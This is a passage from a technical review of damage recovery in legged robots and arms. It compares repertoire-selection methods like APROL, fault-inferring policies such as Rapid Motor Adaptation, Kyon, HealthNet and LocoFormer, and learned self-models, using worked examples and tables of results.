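Pautrat and colleagues call their rule for choosing between maps "most likely expected improvement". They tested it on the hexapod and on a simulated arm with five one-metre links. The arm had ten priors, none made for the actual target. The rule brought the arm's tip within 15 cm of the target after seven or eight trials, whereas choosing priors at random or using none took more than 20.

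APROL (Adaptive Prior Selection for Repertoire-based Online Learning) applies a similar idea to a robot that is carrying out a task without resets. A path planner first divides the route into short stages. For the next stage, the robot scores every movement in every repertoire:

score = P(next position | movement, results, repertoire) × P(repertoire | results) × P(movement)

The first factor comes from the Gaussian processes and is higher if the corrected movement is likely to end at the desired position.

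The second measures how well the repertoire's stored movements have matched reality. After each movement, the repertoire it came from receives a closeness value of e^(−k × error²), where k is a positive constant and the error is the distance between the stored and actual end points. APROL averages these values for each repertoire, adds a bonus of m√(ln n / N), and divides by the total across all repertoires. Here m is a constant, n is the number of movements so far and N is the number from that repertoire, so repertoires that APROL has seldom used get a larger bonus.

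The third factor can restrict the search to movements whose stored end points lie near the desired position. This saves computation, but if the permitted distance is too small, it rules out a "forward" command that now makes a useful right turn.

In an invented example, the robot has made three movements from an intact-body repertoire, each ending 20 cm from its stored end point. It has made one from a blocked-leg repertoire, which missed by 10 cm. With k at 50 per square metre and m at 0.1, the calculation gives:

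| | Intact-body repertoire | Blocked-leg repertoire |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average closeness | 0.14 | 0.61 |
| Bonus | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| P(repertoire) | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| Best movement's predicted distance from the desired position | 10 cm | 15 cm |
| Relative likelihood of reaching it | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| Score | 0.13 | 0.25 |

The likelihoods assume that each prediction has a standard deviation of 10 cm in both directions. APROL chooses the movement from the blocked-leg repertoire because that repertoire has been more accurate so far, even though the other movement's predicted end point is closer.

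In the first test, a simulated arm pushed objects to a goal. It had repertoires for seven objects, but in each run the experimenters removed the one that matched the object being pushed. APROL did as well as a version given only a closely matching repertoire, and better than versions given a single randomly chosen repertoire.

The hexapod had 57 repertoires covering combinations of leg damage and floor friction. Again, APROL performed as well as the version with a closely matching repertoire and beat RTE. But RTE used one repertoire drawn at random, which may have been made for damage to a different leg. In its original tests, RTE used a repertoire made for an intact robot, so this test was probably harder for it.

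A physical hexapod with a blocked leg reached its goal within 30 movements in all eight runs. The best reported recovery was 88% of the intact robot's performance, measured by the time taken.

The maze tests by Allard and colleagues were less favourable to APROL, which needed a median of 39 movements in simulation, compared with 28 for ordinary RTE. Allard and colleagues suggest this may be because they gave APROL 21 repertoires instead of 57 and used a different planner. But a hexapod can have one or two damaged legs in 21 ways (six single legs and fifteen pairs), so the repertoires probably covered every kind of damage in the test. Having a suitable repertoire may not be enough if the robot needs too many movements to find it.

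### When the prior is misleading

A misleading repertoire slows learning because each trial corrects only part of it. With RTE's hexapod settings, a trial mainly affects movements that end within about 12 cm of where the tested one ends. If the useful movements end anywhere within 60 cm of the robot, they cover 25 times the area that one trial corrects, so correcting a completely wrong repertoire would take roughly 25 well-spaced trials. A repertoire that was already close to reality would need far fewer.

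When a robot searches for its fastest gait, it also matters whether the prior is too high or too low. Pautrat and colleagues cite earlier findings that a prior that is too high causes excessive exploration, because every real result looks disappointing. If a map predicts 0.40 metres per second for gaits that reach only 0.20, the robot keeps trying other gaits in search of the predicted speed. A prior that is too low makes the first mediocre results look promising, so the robot stays near them and may miss a faster gait.

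When no repertoire resembles the damage, the selection rule still favours one of them, because the repertoire probabilities always sum to 1. The Gaussian processes can then correct that repertoire's predictions. The APROL paper warns that several repertoires may be no better than one in this situation, as happened in Pautrat and colleagues' simulation with two shortened legs. Adding repertoires makes a close match more likely but can lengthen the search.

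Repertoires that don't cover the damage sometimes help anyway because they cover another relevant condition. In one of Pautrat and colleagues' simulated tests, a damaged robot had to climb stairs, but its repertoires covered only intact robots, and none was made for those stairs. Choosing between the repertoires produced better gaits than choosing one at random or using only the one for flat ground.

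Correcting predictions does not add movements to the repertoire. In the physical maze, the robot running ordinary RTE had trouble turning left because its right middle leg was missing. If no stored movement produces a good left turn on the damaged body, the robot has to take a longer route. Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues suggest that a robot could use its recorded movements to update the simulator and build a new repertoire, perhaps once a day.

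### Work since 2025

Recent work has kept some of these ideas but has seldom combined all three of the repertoire, learned corrections and planner. Grillotti and colleagues, for example, searched URSA's repertoire with Intelligent Trial and Error rather than a planner. Much recent research on four-legged robots instead builds the response to faults into the policy, as Gravina and colleagues did with Kyon.

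Other researchers have used repertoires for problems that don't involve broken hardware. *Discovering Diverse Planning Policies for Multimodal Embodied Agents with Quality-Diversity Optimization* (2026) stores varied planning policies and switches between them when an agent stops making progress. In a visual navigation test, the usual policy guided the agent until it stalled, a stored policy took over briefly, and then the usual policy resumed control. This tests whether variety helps an agent get unstuck, but not whether it can compensate for a damaged body.

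*Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage* follows RTE more closely by letting each trial start wherever the last one ended. Its method tests a gait for 0.75 seconds, extends the test if the gait looks promising, and returns to the best gait found so far before trying another. It chooses gaits using predictions learned from longer simulated runs with leg damage.

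In the paper's 108 simulated tasks, the final gait scored 0.086 higher on the 0-to-1 quality scale than the default gait, and the share of nearly useless final gaits fell by about 18 percentage points. However, the method's predictions use information about the damage, including which leg is affected, whereas RTE needs no diagnosis. The paper did not compare the two methods or test its own method on a physical robot.

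The gain was also much smaller when the score included the recovery period. Averaged over the trials and the final gait, the method scored 0.009 higher than a robot that kept its default gait, with a 95% interval from −0.018 to 0.037. A robot close to finishing its task may therefore do just as well by keeping its default gait.

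## Policies that infer the fault from recent movement

Searching a repertoire takes time that a damaged robot may not have. Intelligent Trial and Error needed a median of 66 seconds on its six-legged robot, but a heavy four-legged robot that loses a knee motor in mid-stride could fall within a second or two. The other main approach prepares the policy for faults during training. Engineers break joints at random in the simulator, and the policy learns both to walk with each fault and to infer the fault from its last few commands and how the joints responded. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed once the robot is in use, so after a fault the robot moves differently only because the policy's inputs have changed.

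### Robustness and inference

To respond differently to each fault, a policy trained on broken joints needs inputs that reveal which joint has failed. Without them, it can only learn to be robust, using one compromise behaviour that works tolerably well in every case. A policy that uses inference estimates the fault from the robot's recent movement and adjusts its behaviour accordingly.

Compromising between faults makes a policy worse at handling each one. As an invented example, suppose a four-legged robot walks best with its weight shifted 6 cm to the right when its front left leg has failed, and 6 cm to the left when its front right leg has failed. The two faults are equally likely, and the penalty is the squared distance from the best shift. A policy that can't tell the faults apart minimizes its average penalty by not shifting, which gives a penalty of 36 for either fault. Always shifting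 6 cm to the right would give penalties of 0 and 144, an average of 72. If the policy could identify the failed leg with 90% certainty, it would do best to shift 4.8 cm towards the side that is probably healthy, and the average penalty would fall to about 13.

*RMA* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) compared the two approaches on a simulated Unitree A1. Its method, Rapid Motor Adaptation, estimates conditions such as payload and ground friction from the robot's recent movement. In the tests, conditions changed about once a second on average. The table gives the share of successful runs, from three trained policies per method and 1,000 runs for each.

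| Policy | Success |
| --- | --- |
| Plain robustness | 62.4% |
| Rapid Motor Adaptation | 73.5% |
| The same policy without its estimator | 52.1% |
| Policy given the true conditions | 76.2% |

The policy that inferred the conditions closed most of the performance gap between the robust policy and the one given the true conditions. However, it did worse than the robust policy when it ran without its estimator. A policy that has learned to depend on an estimate can therefore be a poor choice when the estimate is missing or wrong.

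On the physical robot, the policy without its estimator seldom fell under loads above 8 kg, but it didn't move forwards. The full system carried up to 12 kg, about the robot's own weight. None of these experiments involved broken joints. Motor strength varied by only 10% either way in training, and only slightly more in the simulated tests.

### Training with privileged information

An estimator needs correct answers to learn from. The simulator can supply them as privileged information, meaning facts that the deployed policy can't see. Rapid Motor Adaptation uses this information in two phases of training, followed by deployment:

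1. The simulator provides 17 numbers that describe the conditions, including the strength of each of the twelve motors. An encoder network compresses them to eight numbers, called a latent representation. The policy receives these eight numbers along with the current sensor readings and its previous command. Reinforcement learning trains the encoder and the policy together, so the latent representation keeps what is useful for choosing commands.
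2. A second network, the adaptation module, receives the last half-second of readings and commands, which is 50 time steps. It learns to reproduce the eight numbers by minimising the squared difference between its output and the encoder's.
3. On the physical robot, the adaptation module replaces the encoder. It updates its estimate about ten times a second, while the policy runs a hundred times a second.

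In the second phase, Kumar and colleagues had the simulated robot walk with the adaptation module's own estimates, which were poor at first, and used the correct latent numbers only as training targets. The data therefore included the stumbling that follows a wrong estimate. If the robot had always walked with the correct numbers, the module would have learned only from good walking.

Estimating all 17 physical quantities directly worked less well, with a success rate of 56.5%. Kumar and colleagues argue that this is harder than necessary, because different conditions can have the same effect on the readings. If a weak motor and a heavy payload both require a harder push, the policy doesn't need to distinguish them. The argument doesn't apply when the right responses differ, as they would for an overheating motor.

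Newer systems can combine the two training phases. Many reinforcement learning methods train two networks together: an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which predicts how much reward will follow from the current state. Only the actor runs on the robot, so the critic can use privileged information. Gravina and colleagues gave Kyon's critic the true motor torques, joint speeds and foot contacts, and a list marking each joint as healthy or faulty. The critic's encoder compresses all this, together with the ordinary sensor readings, into 32 numbers, r. The actor's encoder has to produce its own version, r̂, from recent sensor readings alone. The training objective is

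total loss = PPO loss + λ × average of (r̂ − r)²

PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is a standard reinforcement learning method that limits how much each update can change the policy. The second term is the alignment loss, which pulls the actor's numbers towards the critic's. Its weight is λ, which Gravina and colleagues set to 1. If r had only two numbers, 0.8 and −0.2, and the actor produced 0.5 and 0, the squared differences would be 0.09 and 0.04, and the alignment loss would be their mean, 0.065.

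The alignment loss gives the encoder a correction for each of its 32 numbers, while the reward measures only how well the robot walked. The actor could in principle learn to infer faults from the reward alone, but across five training runs per version, the policy earned less reward without the alignment loss. The full method came closest to a version whose actor received all the privileged information.

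### Breaking joints in the simulator

Several groups extended this kind of training from mild variation to broken joints. *Saving the Limping* (2022) simulated a locked joint by confining it to a narrow range of angles. It broke joints at random moments because the effect of a fault depends heavily on what the robot is doing at the time. For example, a knee that locks while the leg is bearing weight calls for a different reaction from one that locks in mid-swing. According to Zhang and colleagues, the random joint masking method of Kim, Shin and Kim (2024) disabled joints at random during training and added a network to estimate the joints' condition.

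For Kyon, Gravina and colleagues picked one of the twelve joints and a moment in the episode at random. From that moment, the simulator multiplied the joint's torque by a fraction. The fraction started at 0.25 for every joint, because learning to walk would be harder if the motor were completely dead from the start. Each time the simulated robot followed its speed commands well enough with a faulty joint, that joint's fraction dropped by 0.0125. After twenty successes, the motor produced no torque.

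This schedule gave the policy few if any examples of a joint at 60% strength, because ordinary domain randomisation changed joint stiffness by at most 20% and the simulated faults left a joint with 25% of its torque or less. The policy may still cope with such a joint, since its behaviour could vary smoothly between the cases it learned, but the paper gives no separate results for half-strength motors. Zhong and colleagues also trained with faults that left a joint with 0 to 25% of its strength.

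Physical tests usually use software to imitate a fault, because deliberately breaking a motor is expensive and can be dangerous. For a locked joint, *Saving the Limping* used a "softlock" that kept the joint near the position it held when the fault began. *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) restricted a joint's range by applying very stiff control whenever it left the permitted angles. Gravina and colleagues scaled the torque on the physical Kyon as they had in the simulator. Such tests show that a policy can cope with the real robot's weight, friction and delays. But the imitated fault is almost identical to the one in training, whereas a motor that has actually failed might also grind, stick or send false readings.

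### Step timing and sensor history on Kyon

Besides the twelve joint targets, Kyon's policy outputs a number that sets how fast the robot steps:

step frequency = 1.25 + 1.25 × output

An output of 0.2 gives a frequency of 1.5 cycles per second. This frequency drives a clock for each leg, and the policy earns a reward when the feet touch the ground in time with their clocks. Gravina and colleagues left damaged legs out of this reward, so a broken leg that misses a step doesn't reduce it, and the policy can use that leg in whatever way helps.

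They argue that step timing matters more for heavy robots. A small robot can often recover with quick corrective steps, but a 68 kg robot has less torque to spare and more momentum to control. To test this, they compared their policy with one that set only the joint targets. Each controlled a simulated Kyon that lost power in its front left knee while walking on flat ground at 0.7 metres per second.

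Both policies switched to walking on three legs. The policy without a learned step frequency made irregular extra foot contacts, mostly while the right hind leg alone was supporting the body. The policy with a learned step frequency kept a regular rhythm. It raised the frequency when only one foot was on the ground and lowered it when two were, which would shorten the least stable part of each cycle. The robot's healthy joints also accelerated less sharply under this policy. However, the two policies were trained with different rewards for foot movement, so the learned step frequency may not account for all of these differences.

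Gravina and colleagues also varied how many successive sets of readings the actor received, from one to seven. Going from one set to two gave by far the largest improvement, both in reward and in how closely the actor's 32 numbers matched the critic's. Further sets added little. The researchers chose three, which span only 0.04 seconds.

Two readings are nearly enough because each already includes the gap between every joint's angle and its target, so a dead knee under load produces a large gap at once. A healthy knee can also lag briefly when the foot lands. The actor doesn't receive joint speeds directly, but a second reading shows whether the joint is moving back towards its target or further away. Slight weakness would probably take longer to detect, because its effect is closer in size to the sensor noise.

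The evidence for uneven ground comes entirely from simulation. The policy trained on pyramids with steps of 4, 8 and 12 cm. In the main evaluation, 1,024 simulated robots crossed the same terrain for 25 seconds, and each lost power in a random joint after five seconds. Gravina and colleagues then moved the policy to a second simulator, connected through the communication software the physical robot uses. There, Kyon climbed stairs with 10 cm steps after a hip fault and crossed 13-degree ramps after a knee fault.

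In all these simulations, the policy received the height of the ground around each foot. The physical Kyon had no system for measuring this, so the team set those inputs to zero and tested the robot on a flat floor. Photographs show the robot continuing to walk after its left hind knee loses power. The paper does not report how many attempts the team made or how often the robot fell.

### Estimating the health of each joint

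Kyon's 32 numbers have no obvious meaning to a person. Zhang and colleagues instead trained a network called HealthNet to estimate the health of each joint. HealthNet receives the ten most recent pairs of readings and commands, plus the current readings. Its training loss is

health loss = average over all joints of (estimated health − true health)²

The policy then receives the current readings and the estimated health values. A technician could read the same values, or an engineer could use them to trigger a fallback.

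Zhang and colleagues tested HealthNet in simulation on the Go2, Cassie, a seven-jointed arm and Walker, a simple two-legged figure that moves in only two dimensions. Degraded joints had a health of 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 or 0. They compared HealthNet with two baselines, one trained only on healthy joints and one trained on the same degraded joints but without HealthNet. The results are averages over three training runs with different random seeds. The first eight rows of the table show average reward per run, and the last three show success rates.

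| Task | Trained on healthy joints | Trained on degraded joints | With HealthNet | Gain over first baseline | Gain over second baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walker, walking | 633 | 642 | 776 | 22% | 21% |
| Walker, running | 237 | 267 | 370 | 56% | 39% |
| Walker, walking backwards | 489 | 589 | 736 | 50% | 25% |
| Walker, running backwards | 184 | 239 | 318 | 72% | 33% |
| Go2, flat ground | 12.4 | 18.2 | 36.1 | 192% | 98% |
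| Go2, rough ground | 18.0 | 20.5 | 27.9 | 55% | 36% |
| Cassie, flat ground | 14.9 | 16.9 | 52.1 | 250% | 209% |
| Cassie, rough ground | 16.9 | 20.6 | 38.3 | 126% | 86% |
| Arm, stacking cubes | 12.2% | 11.1% | 27.4% | 15.2 points | 16.3 points |
| Arm, opening a drawer | 59.6% | 64.8% | 72.6% | 13.0 points | 7.8 points |
| Arm, picking up objects | 40.6% | 42.0% | 46.5% | 5.9 points | 4.5 points |

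The second baseline is more informative because it separates the effect of experience with faults from the effect of knowing the current fault. Experience alone helped only modestly on most tasks and slightly reduced success at stacking cubes. The paper's headline gains are all measured against the first baseline. Against the second, the Go2's gain on flat ground is roughly half as large.

The second baseline removed the ten-step history along with HealthNet, so the policy received only the current readings. Some of the gain may therefore come from having a history at all, rather than from explicit health estimates. In the work of Zhong and colleagues, the leg policy receives the last 30 sets of readings directly, while the fault estimator receives only the last five. The robot still fell far more often without the estimator. This suggests that training on fault labels helps a policy use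 information it already receives.

Information about which joints are weak also improves performance. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the separate health values with a single number for the whole robot, performance fell to 82.3% of the full method's.

HealthNet beat the first baseline in 94.3% of the fault conditions tested on the Go2, but only 84.2% for Cassie and 81.8% for the arm. In most tests, each joint's health stayed the same throughout the run, so we can learn little from the averages about how the robots would handle the moment a joint fails.

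With four health levels and twelve joints, there are about 32 million ways to degrade eight joints at once. Zhang and colleagues tested 256 of them on each Go2 and Cassie task. A policy of this kind can't be trained on most combinations, so it has to generalise from a sample.

### Experts for different faults

A robot may need very different movements for different faults. A healthy four-legged robot can trot, but one missing a leg has to balance on the other three, and one missing both hind legs has to drag its body. Turrisi and colleagues argue that these behaviours can interfere with each other when they share one network, because a change that improves the trot may worsen the dragging.

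Their policy for the Go2 has a shared encoder followed by four smaller networks, called experts, one for each condition that their fault classifier can report. The robot runs only the expert for the diagnosed condition, so the computation per step is

cost = encoder + selected expert

Turrisi and colleagues describe an alternative that blends the outputs of all the experts, with another network learning how much weight to give each one. Such a system would have to run the encoder and all four experts. They tested their own design only against a single ordinary network.

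In simulations with 8,192 robots, the experts and the single network performed about equally on a healthy robot. The experts outperformed the single network when one leg failed, and their advantage was greatest with both hind legs disabled. Turrisi and colleagues then reduced the three layers of each network from 128 units to 32. The small experts earned about as much reward as the large single network.

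Each expert learns only from robots with its own fault, so adding experts requires more simulated robots in training. Turrisi and colleagues used more than 16,384 to give each expert about 4,096. They didn't test failures of the right legs alone, which they regard as mirror images of left-leg failures. A policy with separate experts for the healthy robot, every single-leg failure and every two-leg failure would need eleven experts, or about 45,000 simulated robots at the same rate. Sharing more of the network between experts, or mirroring the commands for opposite legs, could reduce that number.

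Choosing a single expert also makes diagnostic errors more serious. If the classifier identifies a failed front leg when a hind leg has failed, the robot shifts its weight onto the broken leg. Blending experts would reduce the effect of such an error when the classifier is unsure, but the average of two gaits may not work. For example, if one expert swings a leg forwards while another holds it still to support the robot, the average is a half-length step at the wrong moment.

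*Multi-Task Learning of Active Fault-Tolerant Controller for Leg Failures in Quadruped robots* (2024) trains three distinct gaits, for healthy, restricted and weak joints. Zhang and colleagues describe AcL (2025) as first learning several fault-specific behaviours, then training one student network to reproduce them all. The robot then doesn't need to switch between experts, but a single network again has to hold every behaviour. DreamFLEX (2025) keeps a single locomotion policy and uses estimated joint faults to adjust it on rough ground. Gravina and colleagues criticise AcL and DreamFLEX for penalising ground contact by a damaged leg, since a leg with one dead joint may still help with balance.

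### A legged robot with an arm

A leg fault is more dangerous when a four-legged robot has an arm. To pick something up from the floor, the robot tilts its body towards the object, which puts more weight on the nearest leg. If that leg is damaged, the tilt can make the robot fall.

Zhong and colleagues built their controller, FT-WBC, for a Go2 with a six-jointed arm. One policy controls the arm and requests a body tilt, and another controls the legs. A posture module between them takes the requested tilt and the estimated fault probabilities and outputs a safer tilt. During the first 3,000 rounds of training, the policies received the true fault labels, because the estimator's early guesses would have disrupted their learning.

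In one simulated test, the robot reached for a target near its front left leg while that leg's knee had only 25% of its strength. The leg carried 30.3% of the robot's weight without the posture module and 20.0% with it. When the motor that swings the leg forwards and backwards had failed completely, the module reduced the load only from 41.4% to 39.2%.

The table shows average results from simulated tests of single-joint faults. Workspace is the volume, in cubic metres, in which the arm could reach its targets.

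| Version | Survival, 10% strength | Survival, no power | Workspace, 10% strength | Workspace, no power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier controller with no fault handling | 37.5% | 29.4% | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Without the fault estimator | 67.7% | 52.5% | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| Without the posture module | 90.2% | 70.3% | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Full FT-WBC | 91.8% | 80.8% | 0.73 | 0.66 |

The posture module added little when the joint kept 10% of its strength, but raised survival by about ten percentage points when the joint had no power. For one weakened hip joint, the robot did slightly better without the module, which sometimes restricts the body more than a mild fault requires. Knee faults remained the hardest. With an unpowered front left knee, the robot survived 67.2% of simulated trials with the full controller.

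Zhong and colleagues had the physical robot pick up an object from the floor and place it on a table, with 20 trials for each combination of fault severity and table height. With a joint at 10% strength, it succeeded 19 times at 50 cm, 18 at 75 cm and 16 at 90 cm. With a dead joint, it succeeded 18, 16 and 13 times. It fell in six of the 120 trials, so many of the failures were missed placements. The team didn't run the other versions on the physical robot, so only the simulations show how much each part contributed. They also tested locked joints, which the training had left out.

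### Long memory and many bodies

Each policy described so far controls a single type of robot. In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) of the robotics company Skild AI trained one policy on about 100,000 randomly generated robots with two or four legs, some of them on wheels. The policy receives no description of the body it controls and has to infer it from how the robot responds, so a robot with a broken leg resembles another unfamiliar body.

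A policy needs more evidence to infer a robot's whole body than to find one dead motor. LocoFormer uses a transformer, a type of network that can draw on selected parts of its past inputs. It divides the past into segments of 128 time steps, and each layer can reach one segment further back than the layer below. Six layers therefore give it a memory of up to 7 × 128 = 896 steps, or about 18 seconds at 50 steps a second.

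During training, the simulated robot can make several attempts at walking in each episode, and its memory carries over from one attempt to the next. The policy is trained to maximise the total reward across all attempts, so it benefits from using information about its body from an early fall in later attempts.

Liu and colleagues tested the policy in simulation on ten real robot designs that it had not trained on, with 1,000 environments per robot. The scores below show how far the robots moved towards a goal, on a scale from 0 to 1. TRON1 is a two-legged robot without ankle joints.

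| Policy | Average of ten robots | TRON1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LocoFormer, immediately | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| LocoFormer, after five seconds to adapt | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Given a description of the body, but only a 64-step memory | 0.78 | 0.07 |
| Older type of memory network (GRU) | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Trained on the robot being tested | 0.99 | 1.00 |

On average, a long memory helped more than an exact description of the body. Kyon's policy needs only two or three readings, but it trained on Kyon alone, so it only has to identify which joint has failed.

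All ten robots in this comparison had complete, working bodies, so the evidence on adapting to damage comes only from demonstrations on physical robots. After the experimenters locked one knee of a walking Go2 in software, the robot tipped forwards, then shifted its weight back and walked on three legs within two to three seconds. After they cut off the lower parts of a robot's legs, it stepped in place at first, then began to walk with large thigh movements after 7–8 seconds according to the main text, or "tens of seconds" according to a caption.

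Liu and colleagues don't report how many times they attempted each demonstration, how often the robot failed or how another policy would have performed in the same tests. Their claim that the policy "can control any kind of robot body" therefore goes well beyond what they measured. They also describe the damage as absent from training, but the training varied joint limits and control strength widely, and a locked joint is close to a joint with very narrow limits.

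In another demonstration, a robot walking on two legs without working ankles fell on its first attempt and walked steadily on its third. It improved without any change to the network's weights, because the network's memory kept a record of the earlier falls. This trial and error suits only robots that can survive a few falls. Training also took about 500 times as much computation as training a policy for one robot.

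### Compared with trial and error

The clearest advantage of inferring the fault is speed. Zhong and colleagues' estimator identified a faulty joint in 0.05 seconds, less than a thousandth of the time that Intelligent Trial and Error typically needed. The robot also doesn't have to interrupt its task to test unfamiliar gaits. Because the simulated joints can fail in mid-stride, the policy can learn to handle the first stumble, which happens before a repertoire search would begin.

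However, engineers have to anticipate the kinds of fault, which the 2015 hexapod map did not require. Kyon's policy learned from motors that lost torque, and covering a different kind of fault, such as a reversed wire, would normally mean adding it to the simulator and retraining. Training can be quick by the standards of robot learning; Rapid Motor Adaptation took about 27 hours on a desktop computer.

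A repertoire search also abandons a gait that turns out to be slow. The fixed policies in this section keep correcting the robot's balance and can update their estimates as new readings arrive. But most of them never compare two gaits on the damaged robot, so if it limps badly, they cannot test whether another gait would be faster.

Errors in the simulator can also mislead an inference policy, which has no physical trials to correct them. If a physical knee has more friction than any simulated one, it will lag behind its targets much as a knee with a weak motor would, and the policy may start using a healthy leg less. Varying friction during training reduces this risk, but it also makes mild weakness harder to recognise, because more healthy joints lag in the training data.

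It is hard to judge from the published results whether these advantages outweigh the drawbacks. Gravina, Zhang, Zhong, Turrisi, Liu and their colleagues all compared their policies with other trained policies, but none of them ran a repertoire search on the same robot with the same damage.

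## Revising the robot's model of its own body

Repertoires and fault-trained policies both rely on movements prepared before the damage. The third approach gives the robot a self-model, which predicts how its body will respond to a command. After a fault, the robot gathers new data, corrects the model until its predictions match the new data, and plans with the corrected model.

The robot can use one self-model for many tasks. If the model predicts that a command will move the body 4 cm forwards and turn it 3 degrees to the right, a planner can use that prediction to reach a door, avoid a hole or turn round. Hu, Chen and Lipson (2025) argue in *Egocentric visual self modeling for autonomous robot dynamics prediction and adaptation* that it makes sense to model the body separately because a robot's tasks and surroundings change often while its body stays much the same. When damage does change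 the body, the robot can use one corrected model for every task.

### Rival models of one body

In 2006, researchers at Cornell University tested the idea on a four-legged robot with eight motorised joints. The robot started without a description of how its parts fitted together. Its only information about the effect of a movement came from two sensors that measured how far its body tilted. It worked as follows:

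1. Make a random movement and record the tilt.
2. Search for 15 candidate models of the body whose simulated tilt matches the recordings so far.
3. Search for a movement on which the candidates' predictions disagree most.
4. Make that movement, add the result to the recordings and return to step 2.
5. After 16 movements, use the most accurate model to plan a gait in simulation, then walk with it.

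Step 3 is a form of active diagnosis. Suppose three candidate models predict tilts of 4, 5 and 4 degrees for one movement, and 1, 6 and 12 degrees for another. The second movement is the better test because any result would contradict at least two of the models.

The researchers then removed the lower part of one leg. The robot resumed revising its best model, but could now change only the lengths of the parts, not their arrangement. The table compares the robot's way of choosing movements with two simpler ones. The researchers ran each method 30 times before the damage and 30 times after it, with 16 physical movements per run and a similar amount of simulation.

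| Choice of movements | Runs that found the correct arrangement of parts | Mean error in the damaged leg's length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All random, with modelling at the end | 7 of 30 | 5.6 cm |
| Random, alternating with modelling | 8 of 30 | 4.6 cm |
| Chosen for disagreement | 13 of 30 | 2.2 cm |

Alternating between movement and modelling made little difference before the damage, so most of the gain came from choosing informative movements. Even with these movements, the robot got its body plan wrong in more than half of the runs. The researchers continued with the model from the run whose candidates agreed best, a criterion the robot could apply by itself. After the damage, the robot used its corrected model to plan a new gait and kept moving forwards.

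The 2.2 cm error was more than a fifth of the leg's remaining 9.7 cm, so a rough model was enough for a usable gait. Searching only over leg lengths made the search easier, but it was suited to a shortened leg. If a motor had weakened instead, the search could only have returned the leg length whose effects were closest to those of a weak motor.

### Self-models learned from a camera

Later self-models replaced the simulated skeleton with a neural network trained on images. In *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies*, Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2021) trained a network to predict whether the robot's body occupies a given point in space at a given set of joint angles. Its predictions were accurate to about 1% of the workspace, or 1 cm for a robot with a reach of a metre. A planner can use such a model to keep the robot clear of obstacles, and a mismatch between the predicted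 and observed shape can reveal where the body has changed.

Hu and colleagues put the camera on the robot itself, a small four-legged machine with twelve motors. The camera looks down at the ground ahead. The self-model receives five images taken over 83 milliseconds, the twelve current joint commands and the next twelve. It predicts six numbers that describe how far the body will move and turn. The robot runs 100 possible commands through the model and carries out the one with the best predicted result.

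The second image in the sequence helped most, as the second set of joint readings did for Kyon. The prediction error fell from 0.042 with one image to 0.029 with two, and only to 0.027 with five. Two images show how the ground is moving past as well as where it is.

The robot detects damage by comparing its predicted movement with a measurement. Hu and colleagues trained a second network to estimate the body's actual movement from seven successive images, without the commands as input. The difference between this estimate and the first network's prediction is called the residual. When the experimenters cut the end of the right hind leg in half, the residual grew and the robot veered to the right as it tried to walk forwards.

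The robot then spent about 30 minutes making varied movements on its damaged leg, which gave 7,000 steps of data. The second network measured the movement at each step, and the self-model trained on these measurements. The self-model's prediction error fell, and the robot walked forwards again. The demonstration covered one kind of damage to one leg, so it provides little evidence of how often the method would succeed.

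The measurements may also be less reliable than they look, because the second network learned from the same simulated data as the original self-model. If a broken leg tilts the camera further than it tilted in that data, the network may measure the movement incorrectly, and the self-model will learn the same error. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that moving ground, blocked views and sudden changes of light can also cause errors.

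A camera that watches the robot from outside has similar problems. In *Robust Visual Embodiment*, Rezvani, Mahmood and Chhabra (2025) tested the Free-Form Kinematic Self-Model, which learns a robot's shape and joints from video of its movements. The system first separates the robot from a plain white background by colour. When the researchers added blur, random black and white pixels, and simulated electronic noise to the images, the model's reconstruction of the body got markedly worse. On a 3D-printed arm with four joints, separation by colour failed altogether when the background was cluttered.

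They report nearly normal performance after adding filters for each type of noise and a network that recognises the robot's outline. Without such measures, dust on the lens could trigger the same alarm as a bent arm, and a robot that revised its model in response would make an accurate model worse.

A robot's model of its body can match the images perfectly and still be wrong, because an arm twice the size at twice the distance looks the same to a single camera. In *Analytic Robot Self-Model*, Chen and Tan (2026) therefore use images to work out which parts move together, and a small number of measured gripper positions to find each joint's axis in real units. On a physical arm with six joints, the model's median error in predicting the gripper's position was 6.4 mm, compared with 11.7 mm for the standard model after calibration. Because the result is a set of explicit joint axes rather than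 a network's weights, an engineer could in principle see which axis had shifted after a collision.

### Starting weights that adapt in a few steps

Retraining for half an hour is too slow for a robot in the middle of a task. Meta-learning tries to shorten the process by preparing the network to be corrected. Ordinary training looks for weights that predict well straight away, whereas meta-learning looks for starting weights that predict well after a small update on recent data. In plain notation, it chooses θ to minimise

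average over simulated faults of Loss(θ′, next data), where θ′ = θ − α × gradient of Loss(θ, recent data)

Here θ is the set of starting weights, α is the size of the update, and the loss is the squared difference between predicted and measured movement. Changing the weights along the gradient increases the loss fastest, so subtracting the gradient reduces the loss.

A model with a single weight shows how one update works. It predicts a knee's movement as weight × command, so the correct weight equals the joint's health.

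1. The starting weight is 0.8. For a command of 0.5 radian, the model predicts a movement of 0.4.
2. The knee has dropped to 60% health and moves 0.3, so the squared error is 0.01.
3. The gradient is 2 × 0.5 × (0.4 − 0.3) = 0.1.
4. With α at 1, the new weight is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7.
5. For the next command of 0.5, the model predicts 0.35. The squared error is now 0.0025, a quarter of what it was.

A second update would bring the weight to 0.65. Meta-training repeats these steps for many simulated faults and adjusts the starting weight to reduce the error in step 5. If the joint's health were equally likely to be 1, 0.6 or 0.2, the best starting weight would be the average, 0.6.

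The choice of starting weights matters more in a network with many thousands of weights, because a few updates that correct the prediction for a weak knee could easily spoil the predictions for a healthy hip. Meta-training measures the error on the data that follow the update, so it penalises starting weights that lead to this problem.

Nagabandi and colleagues applied this kind of method in 2018 to a robot with a disabled joint and one with a missing leg. Each robot updates the model from its most recent movements and then plans with the updated model, so the policy needs no retraining. *Adaptive Prior Selection for Repertoire-based Online Adaptation in Robotics* called the early results promising but raised two objections. Meta-training takes far more computation than ordinary training, because it has to test how well each version of the model learns. The method also assumes that one starting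 point suits every future change.

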